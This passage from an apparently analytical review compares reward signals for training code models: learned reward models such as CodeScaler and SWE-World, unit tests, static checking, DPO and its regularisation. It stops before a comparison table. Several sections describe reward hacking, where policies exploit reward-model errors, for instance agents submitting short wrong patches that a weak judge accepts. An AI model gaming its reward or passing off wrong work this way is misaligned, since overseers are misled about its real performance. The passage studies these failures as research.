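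The transformation matters mainly early in training. By step 200, the average raw score had risen from 1.7 to 8.8 and only 2% of scores were negative, so softplus left most scores almost unchanged. The penalty for invalid code had also grown much larger, since that code still received 0 while a typical program received nearly 9. By step 250, the share of invalid answers had fallen from 30–37% to about 7% for the 8B model and 1.3% for the 14B model.

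To measure the effect of these steps, Zhu and colleagues added them to Skywork and trained the 8B model again. The four-benchmark average rose from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler while keeping the steps raised it to 38.6. The steps therefore account for about 2.7 points of the total gain, and the better reward model accounts for the other 6.6.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test CodeScaler without the syntax check and the transformation, so we don't know how well it would do without them. They also added both steps at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped more.

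### Training on problems without tests

A reward model is most useful for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems by combining topics, such as graph colouring and dynamic programming, from existing problems. They added these to the 24,000 DeepCoder problems and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on all 44,000, using only CodeScaler's scores as the reward.

The average reached 39.60, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model. CodeScaler had already reached 38.56 on the original 24,000 problems, so the new problems added only about one point. The CodeForces score rose by 2.6 points, while the CodeContests score fell by 0.3.

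The new problems may have helped mainly by reducing repetition. If each update used 128 problems, as the listed batch size suggests, 250 updates would cover 32,000 problems, which is more than one pass through the original 24,000 but less than one pass through the larger set. The new problems might therefore help more in a longer run. When Zhu and colleagues extended training on the original set to 650 updates, the solve rate was still rising.

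The other two reward models did badly on the larger set. With Skywork, the policy's answers became extremely long and its reward fell rapidly. The policy's best result before this happened was 30.98. With AceCodeRM, performance got steadily worse during training, and the reported average was 32.43.

Skywork's collapse may have happened because the answers became too long to finish within the 16,384-token limit, leaving no complete program to score. The collapse doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking, in which the score rises while quality falls. Whatever the cause, a reward model that chooses well between finished programs can still make training unstable.

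### The tests behind the reward model

CodeScaler was trained on preference pairs from a test-based training run, so it replaces tests only in a second run. In the main 8B comparison, it scored attempts by the same model at the same problems as in the first run.

CodeScaler's scores on those problems may partly reflect memorized test results. It was trained on passing and failing programs for each problem, so it could score new programs by their similarity to these, which is easier than scoring programs for an unseen problem.

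CodeScaler also outperformed tests as a reward on two other problem sets, so it learned more than the answers to particular DeepCoder problems. However, the tests in those sets are machine-written, which makes them a weaker baseline.

The comparison also leaves out the computing time used by the first run. A developer who already has tests could use the same computing time for a longer test-based run. Zhu and colleagues showed that a policy trained with CodeScaler keeps improving for up to 650 updates, but they didn't train one with tests for as long. It's therefore unclear whether building a reward model for a second run is better than running test-based training for longer.

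### Predicting test results in whole projects

Replacing tests could save more work in real projects, where each task needs its own working environment. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) trains coding agents without running any project code. The agent reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run a program, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits a patch, a second model predicts the test results and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

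This second model has far more information than CodeScaler, which gets only the problem and a program. Its input includes the issue, the agent's patch, the original programmer's fix and the tests. It writes out its reasoning and a predicted test report before assigning the reward. Sun and colleagues trained it on the results of real test runs.

The 32-billion-parameter version, used as the training reward, agreed with real tests on 75.4% of a sample of attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about 77% of the correct patches and 27% of the wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.5. In the bandit model of Rad and colleagues, that is accurate enough for a policy to improve, as long as the policy doesn't learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

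Sun and colleagues first trained the agents to imitate successful sessions, then used reinforcement learning with the predicted rewards. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0% (15 more tasks solved) and a 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 25.6% to 30.0% (22 more). These scores come from running real tests.

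Sun and colleagues also trained a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. In a comparison with limited training data, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When the less accurate version without reasoning provided the training reward, the agent began submitting short, wrong patches after about 20 steps, and the reward model accepted them.

Sun and colleagues say their method performs at least as well as training with real execution. They tested this directly only for the imitation stage, where an agent trained on 5,700 simulated sessions scored 52.2% and one trained on the same number of real sessions scored 51.4%. They didn't run the reinforcement learning stage with real tests, so its gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points have no such comparison.

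The method still needs someone to write the tests, but it doesn't need to run them, which could help with projects that don't build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks without checking whether the projects would build, but they used these tasks only for imitation. Their reinforcement learning tasks all came from collections that already had working environments.

### A reward with neither tests nor a reward model

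Comparisons between tests and reward models leave out cheaper alternatives. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards that need no trained judge:

- **Format:** whether the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- **Syntax:** whether the code parses.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code resembles a reference solution.
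- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unused variables and poor style without running the code.
- **Execution:** the share of tests that the code passes.

They trained four models with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems from the AceCoder collection. Two were ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and two were diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. The table shows each model's average score on five benchmarks for the two most successful rewards.

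| Model | Type | Before training | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Ordinary | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-Coder | Ordinary | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| DiffuCoder | Diffusion | 53.9 | 55.5 | 52.2 |
| Dream-Coder | Diffusion | 58.8 | 61.4 | 59.4 |

Ouyang and colleagues call static checking "a strong alternative" to execution because it did better on three of the four models. It was clearly better on two diffusion models, but the difference on Seed-Coder was only 0.1 points, and training with static checking left Qwen2.5-Coder slightly worse than before.

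The DiffuCoder win also disappeared when Ouyang and colleagues trained that model on easy or medium problems, where static checking lowered its average score by about one point. They used a single random seed throughout, and one problem changes the HumanEval score by 0.6 points, so differences this small may be due to chance.

It's surprising that static checking helped, since Pylint doesn't check whether a program solves the right problem. It could give full marks to a Fibonacci function that returns n(n+1)/2. Perhaps these models could already find the right approach to many of the problems but lost marks through simple errors, such as undefined names, that Pylint can catch. If so, a reward model could produce similar gains without judging correctness well. Comparing it with a static checker would show how much its learned judgement adds, but Zhu and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

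### What each reward costs

Static checking had a clearer advantage in speed. For the two ordinary models, training with execution took about twice as long as training with the simplest rewards (2.06 times for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.93 times for Seed-Coder), while static checking added little time. The claim that static checking cuts training time by up to half is based on these results. For the diffusion models, all the rewards took about the same time because filling in each answer is slow.

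The time savings and the better scores therefore occurred on different models. Seed-Coder came closest to both because static checking matched execution in half the time, but neither reward improved the model by more than about half a point.

Running tests may not explain the whole difference in training time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward also affects how much an ordinary model writes. Rewarding similarity to a short reference solution, for example, led to shorter answers, which made those runs among the fastest.

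Zhu and colleagues report a larger difference in speed, but for choosing between finished answers. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per question to score eight programs, while CURE, the method based on generated tests, took 3.20 seconds. These figures come from 467 CodeForces questions on one GPU:

| Step | CURE | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979 seconds | None |
| Running tests | 517 seconds | None |
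| Scoring with the reward model | None | 146 seconds |

Nearly two-thirds of CURE's time went on writing tests, which a training set such as DeepCoder already includes, so this tenfold difference doesn't mean that CodeScaler makes training ten times faster. Running the tests alone took 1.11 seconds per question, about 3.5 times as long as CodeScaler took.

The figures also leave out the time needed to generate the eight programs, which is the same for both methods. Training requires updating the policy's parameters as well, whichever reward is used. If generation and updating together took 20 seconds per problem, replacing 1.11 seconds of testing with 0.31 seconds of scoring would reduce the total by about 4%. The saving would be larger if the answers were short or the tests slow, and smaller if the tests ran on other processors while the GPU was busy. Zhu and colleagues don't report how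 long training took with each reward.

Training the reward model also takes compute. Zeng and colleagues trained AceCodeRM for 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs (192 GPU-hours). Each of their policy runs took 6 hours on eight newer H100s (48 GPU-hours), and they report no difference in time between the two rewards. Zhu and colleagues needed a full test-based training run to assemble the data for CodeScaler. Sun and colleagues avoid storing and running thousands of project environments, but they need servers for two 32-billion-parameter models throughout training, and they don't compare the resources each approach requires.

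For a developer who needs to train one policy on problems that already have fast tests, building a reward model first would therefore probably take more computing time than using the tests directly. Reusing the reward model for other policies, or for problems without tests, spreads the computing time needed to build it over more training runs.

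## Why might a learned reward model regularise training?

Paul and colleagues base their claim that reward models have an "implicit regularizing effect in noisy and underspecified settings" on two earlier papers.

Both papers compare training through a reward model with training the policy directly on preference pairs, but neither compares it with training on rewards from running code. A reward model could regularise training relative to the direct method but not relative to tests, so it matters how the effect arises.

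### Training on preferences directly

The usual way to skip the reward model is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the familiar objective of average reward minus a KL penalty. For a fixed reward r, the policy π that maximises this objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

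r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore treats β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), called an implicit reward, as the answer's score and trains the policy with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

For example, if β = 1 and the policy has doubled the probability of one program and halved that of another, their implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. When the policy is used as a reward model, this gap of 1.39 corresponds to an 80% chance that the first program is better. Training widens the gap for every labelled pair, without sampling any programs from the policy.

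### Fewer comparisons for a simpler judge

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the older of the two cited papers, is mostly theoretical. It analyses how many human comparisons are needed to train a policy that is close to the best one, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and answer. When new comparisons can be collected during training, the number needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as d² / ε², a formula that doesn't include the size of the language model.

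They conclude that the amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the reward model, not the policy. This would favour reward models wherever outputs are easy to judge. For instance, a small language model can rate politeness or sentiment accurately even if it writes badly.

However, the theorem partly assumes this conclusion. It considers only policies of the form π_ref × exp(r / β), where r is one of the same d-feature rewards. Such a policy has no more free parameters than its reward, so the policy's size can't matter. A real policy trained with DPO has billions of free parameters.

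The paper's experiments train a 3-billion-parameter chat model, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. In the online runs, this larger model labels the policy's new answers, which adds information that a fixed set of pairs doesn't contain. The runs therefore don't isolate the effect of learning a reward model.

Xiong and colleagues come closer to Paul and colleagues' claim in a short passage on pseudo-labels. Some earlier methods trained a reward model on a fixed set of pairs, used it to label new answers, and then trained the policy on those labels. One of them, RSO, outperformed DPO without any new human labels. Xiong and colleagues compare this to semi-supervised learning, in which a model trained on a few labelled examples labels many more. They suggest, only as a reasonable hypothesis, that a reward model may need fewer examples than a policy to reach a given accuracy.

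### Why a reward model shouldn't help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the puzzle that this hypothesis leaves open. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the labelled pairs. By the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. New answers from the policy don't add any either, because the reward model labels them, not people. Training through a reward model should therefore work no better than training the policy directly on the pairs.

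They prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, where a policy π represents the reward log π(y). The simplest version replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. The argument has three steps:

1. Reward-model training finds the function r with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs.
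2. Direct training minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds the same r. Here r is the log probability of some policy π.
3. Reinforcement learning on r, with the entropy bonus, gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Since r(y) = log π(y), this is just π(y), the policy that direct training had already found.

A second theorem extends the result to a KL penalty, provided the network can represent the ideal policy. Both results hold for any number of preference pairs. The matching condition is fairly realistic, because developers often build a reward model from the same starting network as the policy and change only its last layer.

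### The summarisation experiments

In practice, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts. The models had between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the training data included about 93,000 preference pairs. They compared ordinary DPO on these pairs with the following procedure:

1. Train a reward model on the same pairs, from the same starting checkpoint.
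2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Rank them with the reward model, and make a new pair from the top and bottom summaries.
4. Train the policy with DPO on the new pairs, using the same settings.

Online DPO uses the same training algorithm as ordinary DPO and differs only in its data. With GPT-4o as the judge, it beat ordinary DPO by about 10 to 12 points in win rate. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

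Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are better training data | Their labels come from a reward model that learned only from the old pairs |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both methods used the same regulariser |
| Extra answers make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely raised the win rate |
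| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still helped when every pair came from a single policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this doesn't explain |

Any of these may contribute, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge, but none seems to account for the whole gap.

### The generation–verification gap

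One proposed explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, for example, while solving it may take an hour. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one. If a reward model learns a simple rule for judging summaries, reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule. This regularises training by excluding the many policies that fit the labelled pairs by accident, whereas direct training searches among all policies.

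Swamy and colleagues prove that, again under ideal conditions, direct training would find the same policy if its search were limited to this smaller set. The only practical way they know to limit the search is to train a reward model and then optimise against it.

The explanation assumes that a reward model will learn a simple rule, although one with billions of parameters could learn a very complicated one. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when they could represent complicated ones. One proposed reason is the design of the networks. Another is an effect of the training algorithm, and the paper uses "implicit regularization" in this narrower sense. The tendency applies to policies as well as reward models, so a reward model benefits more only if the task has a simple judging rule to learn.

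Such a rule seems to exist for summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

### Two cases where the advantage vanished

If this explanation is right, online DPO shouldn't help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such cases.

In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries. With so little to write, producing a good answer should be about as easy as recognising one. Online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one point.

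The second experiment made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. To predict this score, a reward model would need to encode the reference summary for each post, and a model that encoded it could simply output it. Online DPO didn't improve the score, but another pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

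The two-word result may have a simpler cause, which is a lack of variety in the samples. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's outputs nearly deterministic. Many of the 25 two-word summaries of a post may therefore have been identical, which would leave little difference between the top and bottom of the ranking. The ROUGE-L result is stronger evidence because those summaries had the normal length.

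Another prediction, still untested, is that with enough preference pairs, direct training should also find the right policy and the gap should close. The gap stayed about the same across all the amounts of data that Swamy and colleagues tried. They think summarisation needs far more pairs than they had. That may be true, but if so, this experiment couldn't have counted against their explanation.

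### What the gap means for code

Code has a large generation–verification gap when tests are the verifier. Running three assertions on a Fibonacci function is much easier than writing the function. But reinforcement learning from tests already uses this gap, because an easy check scores the policy's own attempts. Swamy and colleagues' argument therefore supports both reward models and tests over DPO, and they cite work on verifier-based training as further evidence.

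Swamy and colleagues note that their theory also covers rewards learned from right-or-wrong labels, so the argument applies to a reward model like CodeScaler, which learned from test results. But it covers only the comparison between CodeScaler and DPO on the same 52,574 pairs, not the comparison between CodeScaler and the tests that labelled those pairs.

Code is also harder for a reward model to judge than summaries, because the model must assess a program without running it. Readable code may be simple to recognise, but recognising correct code can require working out what each line does, which may be almost as hard as writing the program. The advantage over DPO could then be small, as it was with ROUGE-L.

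A bias towards simple rules also has a drawback. Suppose a reward model learns that tidy code with careful input checks is usually correct. Reinforcement learning then favours policies that write such code, whether or not it works. The Fibonacci recursion with one wrong character would score well under that rule.

For an underspecified task, a simple learned rule might still be a better reward than the tests. For example, the pylint tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Like a ROUGE-L score, their result depends on information missing from the prompt, so a reward model could predict it only by memorising the name. A model that learned a general idea of a good fix would correctly give a high score to a fix that failed those tests only because it used a different name.

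### Scores that stay finite

A second argument is about how far training pushes a preference. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that the standard method makes two approximations: it replaces comparisons between answers with a score for each answer, and it assumes that a reward model trained on collected answers still works on answers the policy generates later. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first, which causes problems when a preference looks certain.

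An example with a single label shows the problem. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. One person compared them once and preferred A. With β = 1, DPO's loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's as follows.

| A's probability divided by B's | B's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.095 |
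| 100 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so DPO pushes B's probability towards zero based on a single label. If ten people had compared the answers and seven had preferred A, the loss would be lowest with B at 30%. But most datasets have only one label per pair, or a few at most.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens for any β above zero if no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability freely. A larger β slows the process but doesn't change where it ends, so the KL penalty in DPO offers no lasting protection against a preference that looks certain.

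A reward model trained on the same label is also pushed towards certainty, since its loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. In practice it usually stops well short of it, because training is brief and the same parameters have to fit thousands of other pairs. If it stops at a gap of 2, it gives A an 88% chance of being better. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 then makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, and B keeps a probability of 12%. The reward is finite, so the KL penalty can balance it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model protects the policy by failing to fit the labels perfectly.

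This protection can be weak. With β = 0.1, the same gap of 2 makes A about 485 million times as likely as B. A reward model is also not guaranteed to underfit. If it trains long enough on separate pairs, its score gaps grow without limit too.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a different loss can provide the same protection without a reward model. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the gap between implicit rewards a fixed target. In the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the loss is

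(implicit reward of the better answer − implicit reward of the worse answer − 1/2)².

With β = 1, IPO's loss is lowest when A is 1.65 times as likely as B, which leaves B with a probability of 38%. In a small synthetic experiment, DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The overfitting therefore comes from DPO's loss, not from the lack of a reward model as such.

### Answers outside the data

DPO's loss has another weakness, because it depends only on how likely the better answer is relative to the worse one. Suppose that the prompt also has a third answer, C, which appears in no pair, and that the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

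| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly writes A | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Mostly writes C | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |

Fisch and colleagues prove that some policies with the lowest possible DPO loss almost never produce any of the preferred answers in the data. Other researchers have observed the probability of preferred answers falling during DPO training.

A reward model can prevent this because it also scores C. If the scores are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, reinforcement learning with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. But no label covers C, so its score is a guess. If the reward model wrongly gave C a score of 5, the policy would write C 98% of the time. Scoring unlabelled outputs lets a reward model fill gaps in the data, but errors in those scores make over-optimisation possible.

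### Copying a reward model without reinforcement learning

Swamy and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once, because online DPO uses both a reward model and new answers from the policy. Fisch and colleagues test a method that can use a reward model without the new answers. They call it reward model distillation:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs.
2. Use it to score the answers in an existing dataset, once, before policy training begins.
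3. Train the policy so that the gap between the implicit rewards of two answers matches the gap between their reward-model scores, with the squared difference as the loss.

For A and B, the target gap is 2 instead of infinity, so the policy settles at the same ratio of 7.4 that reinforcement learning would give. Fisch and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general if the answers in the dataset are varied enough.

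They also propose a cautious version that trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of a family of plausible reward models. This amounts to adding another KL term to the distillation loss.

Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better than both on biased data, especially in the cautious version. This is the closest the evidence here comes to showing a benefit in "noisy" settings, and it suggests that a reward model can help even without new answers from the policy. But some of the benefit comes from the extra KL term, a regulariser that Fisch and colleagues added on purpose.

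None of this gives reward models an advantage over tests. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the rewards for two programs can never differ by more than 1, however many times training repeats the comparison, whereas the gap between Bradley–Terry scores has no limit. A faulty test can still push the policy in the wrong direction, but the reward stays bounded.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

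*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of the generation–verification account. It compares two ways of scoring an answer with the same language model. An explicit reward model, such as CodeScaler, computes a scalar score from the network's internal representation of the answer. An implicit reward model uses DPO's score, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Even with the same data, loss and starting network, explicit models usually rank new answers more accurately.

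Swamy and colleagues also found this difference and attributed it to the generation–verification gap. They argue that an implicit model has to learn the harder task of writing good answers because it is also a policy.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can reliably recognise correct answers through its implicit reward and still almost never write one. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose training raises the probability of each correct answer sevenfold and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged. With β = 1, correct answers then score about 1.9 points higher than wrong ones. But if the model's chance of writing any correct answer was one in a billion before training, it is now only seven in a billion.

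One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model chose the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, and the explicit model did so in 98.0%. The implicit model never produced a valid route when asked to write one.

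Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. In a simplified setting where the internal representations stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(better) − h(worse)),

where h is the representation of an answer as a list of numbers, and the dot product measures how closely two lists align. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the better answer also gains. In an implicit model, raising the probability of particular words can lower that of other words with the same meaning.

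This effect can be large. In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. On paraphrases of those phrases, explicit models were right every time, while implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Larger experiments with six language models gave more mixed results. The table shows how often each kind of reward model chose the better answer.

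| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

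Explicit reward models handled changes of wording better but had no general advantage on unfamiliar subjects, and those trained on chat were about ten points worse on mathematics and code. These results give no reason to expect an explicit model's advantage in chat to carry over to code.

Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may still explain why policies trained through a reward model outperform those trained with DPO. Their result removes one piece of evidence for that explanation, because the gap no longer accounts for the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model. They also suggest that DPO's dependence on wording could be one reason its policies do worse.

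A reward that ignores wording is useful for code only up to a point. An explicit reward model is probably better at giving a program the same score when only a variable name changes. But it may fail to penalise the one wrong character in the Fibonacci recursion, because the correct and incorrect versions may have similar internal representations.

### Regularisers that developers add

All of these effects are implicit, meaning that nobody adds a term to the loss to produce them. They are easy to confuse with explicit regularisers.

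The most common regulariser is the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues argue that without it, the best policy under a safety reward might refuse to answer anything. But the penalty works with any reward, including test results, so it can't be a special benefit of reward models. Nor does the penalty explain Swamy and colleagues' results, because both of their methods used the same penalty strength. Swamy and colleagues also cite work in which adding a further KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap with online training but didn't close it.

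Other regularisers change the reward model or its scores. Examples are Themis-RM's two extra loss terms and training several reward models, then lowering the score when they disagree. Xiong and colleagues describe a version of the second approach that takes the average score of five models and subtracts a multiple of the variance. If the five scores are all 3, the reward is 3. If they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is still 3 but the variance is 2, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the reward falls to 2. The benefit comes from the deliberate penalty on disagreement, which a single reward model wouldn't provide.

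CodeScaler's lead over tests is also hard to attribute to one cause. Both training runs had the KL penalty, so it can't explain the lead, but graded scores or the softplus function could, without any implicit regularisation. One could separate these effects by giving partial credit in the test-based run, then repeating both runs with a known share of wrong test results. If the reward model regularises training, its lead should grow as that share increases.

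## Does the regularising effect appear when code tests are noisy?

No published study seems to have trained a reward model on faulty test results and compared it with using the same tests directly as the reward. Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of training with faulty rewards, and none makes this comparison, but their survey mostly leaves out learned preference models and could have missed one that does. The existing evidence is a plausible mechanism, a clear result from simulated robots, and a few comparisons on code with conflicting results.

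### How averaging would work

The test suite from the earlier example passes 20% of wrong programs and fails 10% of correct ones at random. If a network trained to predict test results from a program's text can distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, it still can't predict which programs will get a wrong result, because those errors are random. Its best prediction is therefore the average pass rate, which is 0.2 for any wrong program and 0.9 for any correct one. The network then always ranks a correct program above a wrong one, although many of the labels it learned from are wrong.

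Single test results are less reliable. They rank a correct program above a wrong one in 72% of comparisons, tie the two in 26% and rank the wrong one higher in 2%. Preference pairs exclude ties because each pair needs one pass and one failure, so when a pair contains one correct and one wrong program, its label is right about 97% of the time.

In GRPO, averaging out the test errors would recover the whole signal. For a policy that solves a problem 20% of the time, these errors shrink the average advantages of correct and incorrect solutions from +2.0 and −0.5 to about +1.18 and −0.30. Giving every correct solution the average score of 0.9 and every incorrect one the average score of 0.2 restores the original advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.7 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

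All of this depends on the network recognising correct code. If it scores a wrong program as correct, it gives that program 0.9 every time, whereas the tests would fail it four times out of five. A reward model can therefore replace the tests' random errors with repeatable ones.

CodeScaler makes such errors even though its labels come from verified tests. Zhu and colleagues looked at 347 groups of rollouts in which the top-scoring program was wrong. These wrong programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring ones. One task was to count the swaps needed to move black balls to the right and white balls to the left. A short, correct program scored 3.97, while a longer one that moved the balls the opposite way scored 7.53.

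Experiments by Plesner and colleagues showed that training a policy also averages out random errors, with or without a reward model. The errors that a reward model removes most easily therefore do the least damage.

### Errors that repeat

A reward model could help more with test errors that repeat on one problem but not on others. The three Fibonacci assertions accept n(n+1)/2 every time, so more rollouts on that problem don't help the policy. But a reward model learns from thousands of problems, and if formulas that happen to fit a few small inputs usually fail on other problems, the model may learn to score them low.

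Training on preference pairs could help a reward model when test suites miss some bugs. Suppose that only one suite in ten tests an empty list, and that two programs are identical except that one handles empty lists and the other crashes on them. On the other nine problems, both programs pass, so they never form a pair. On the tenth, only the program that handles empty lists passes. Every label that compares the two therefore favours that program, and the reward model could apply the preference to all ten problems.

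If no test suite includes an empty list, the reward model's training data contains no pair in which a program is marked wrong for crashing on one. Otherwise correct programs that crash on empty lists pass every suite, so the model learns to treat them as correct.

The errors Zhang studied in MBPP's tests were concentrated in certain tasks, which is the more favourable case for a reward model. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set of tests. During training, the share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on the others. A reward model could in principle have learned from the tasks with better tests, but Zhang didn't train one.

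Tests that come from a single language model may be less favourable, since the same model could overlook the same cases on every problem.

### Learned rewards for simulated robots

The clearest demonstration that averaging reduces reward noise comes from robotics. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the reward from the robot's situation and gave the policy the prediction instead of the observed reward. In the simplest case, the prediction is the average of N noisy rewards for the same step. If the errors are independent, the prediction has 1/N the variance of a single reward.

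The experiments tested the method on four simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, with ten runs per setting. The three kinds of noise were adding a random number to each reward, replacing some rewards with random values, and withholding some rewards at random. For the first two kinds, the table shows the average gain over the better of two PPO baselines, as a percentage of that baseline's lead over a random policy.

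| Noise level | Random number added | Reward replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8% | −8% |
| 0.1 | +29% | +84% |
| 0.2 | +74% | +98% |
| 0.3 | +90% | +184% |
| 0.4 | +176% | +557% |

The noise level is the standard deviation of the added number in the first results column and the share of rewards replaced in the second. The largest gain, 557%, comes mostly from one robot, HalfCheetah, and falls to 62% without it.

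The learned reward did slightly worse than the baselines when the rewards were accurate, but its advantage generally grew as the rewards became noisier. A regularising effect in code should produce a similar pattern.

But the robots were an easier case, because their rewards had a new random error at every step, while a test suite usually repeats the same errors. Predicting a robot's reward from its position and movement is also much simpler than judging a program from its text.

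### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* contains the most direct early comparison on code, in which a reward model trained on test results worked better as a reward for GRPO than the test results themselves. The developers collected about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts, and every code prompt came with tests. Some had only a few tests, so they considered the pass-or-fail signal "noisy and sub-optimal".

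The developers describe the reward model as more robust than the raw signal and better at generalising, which is close to Paul and colleagues' claim. The reward model's labels came from the same kind of incomplete tests that produced the raw signal.

However, the paper doesn't measure how often the tests were wrong or vary the error rate, so it doesn't show that the improvement depends on noise. A reward model also gives graded scores, which could have helped even with perfect tests. The paper has no partial-credit comparison to separate these explanations.

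DeepSeek later switched from this approach to rule-based rewards for reasoning problems in its R1 model, partly because such rewards are harder to hack.

### CodeScaler on problems with weaker tests

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with tests on three problem sets whose tests differ in quality. DeepCoder's tests were verified against official solutions, while the other two sets have machine-written tests.

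KodCode used GPT-4o to write both the solutions and the tests, and kept them only if the solutions passed and the tests ran every branch of the code. This guarantees that each line runs, but not that the tests include the difficult inputs.

For rStarCoder, GPT-4o wrote functions that generate and check inputs, and QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions to each problem. If most of the solutions gave the same outputs on at least 50 inputs, those outputs became the expected answers. Zhu and colleagues consider this method more reliable than KodCode's, but it can still exclude hard inputs because the solutions disagree on them.

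One example is a problem about counting arrangements of flowers. It allows n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A program that recursively tries every arrangement passes them all, exploring roughly 33,000 paths at n = 9. At n = 30 it would have to explore more than 10¹⁷, too many to finish in practice.

If CodeScaler's advantage comes from resisting test errors, it should be largest on KodCode and smallest on DeepCoder. The table shows the average score on the four benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used before.

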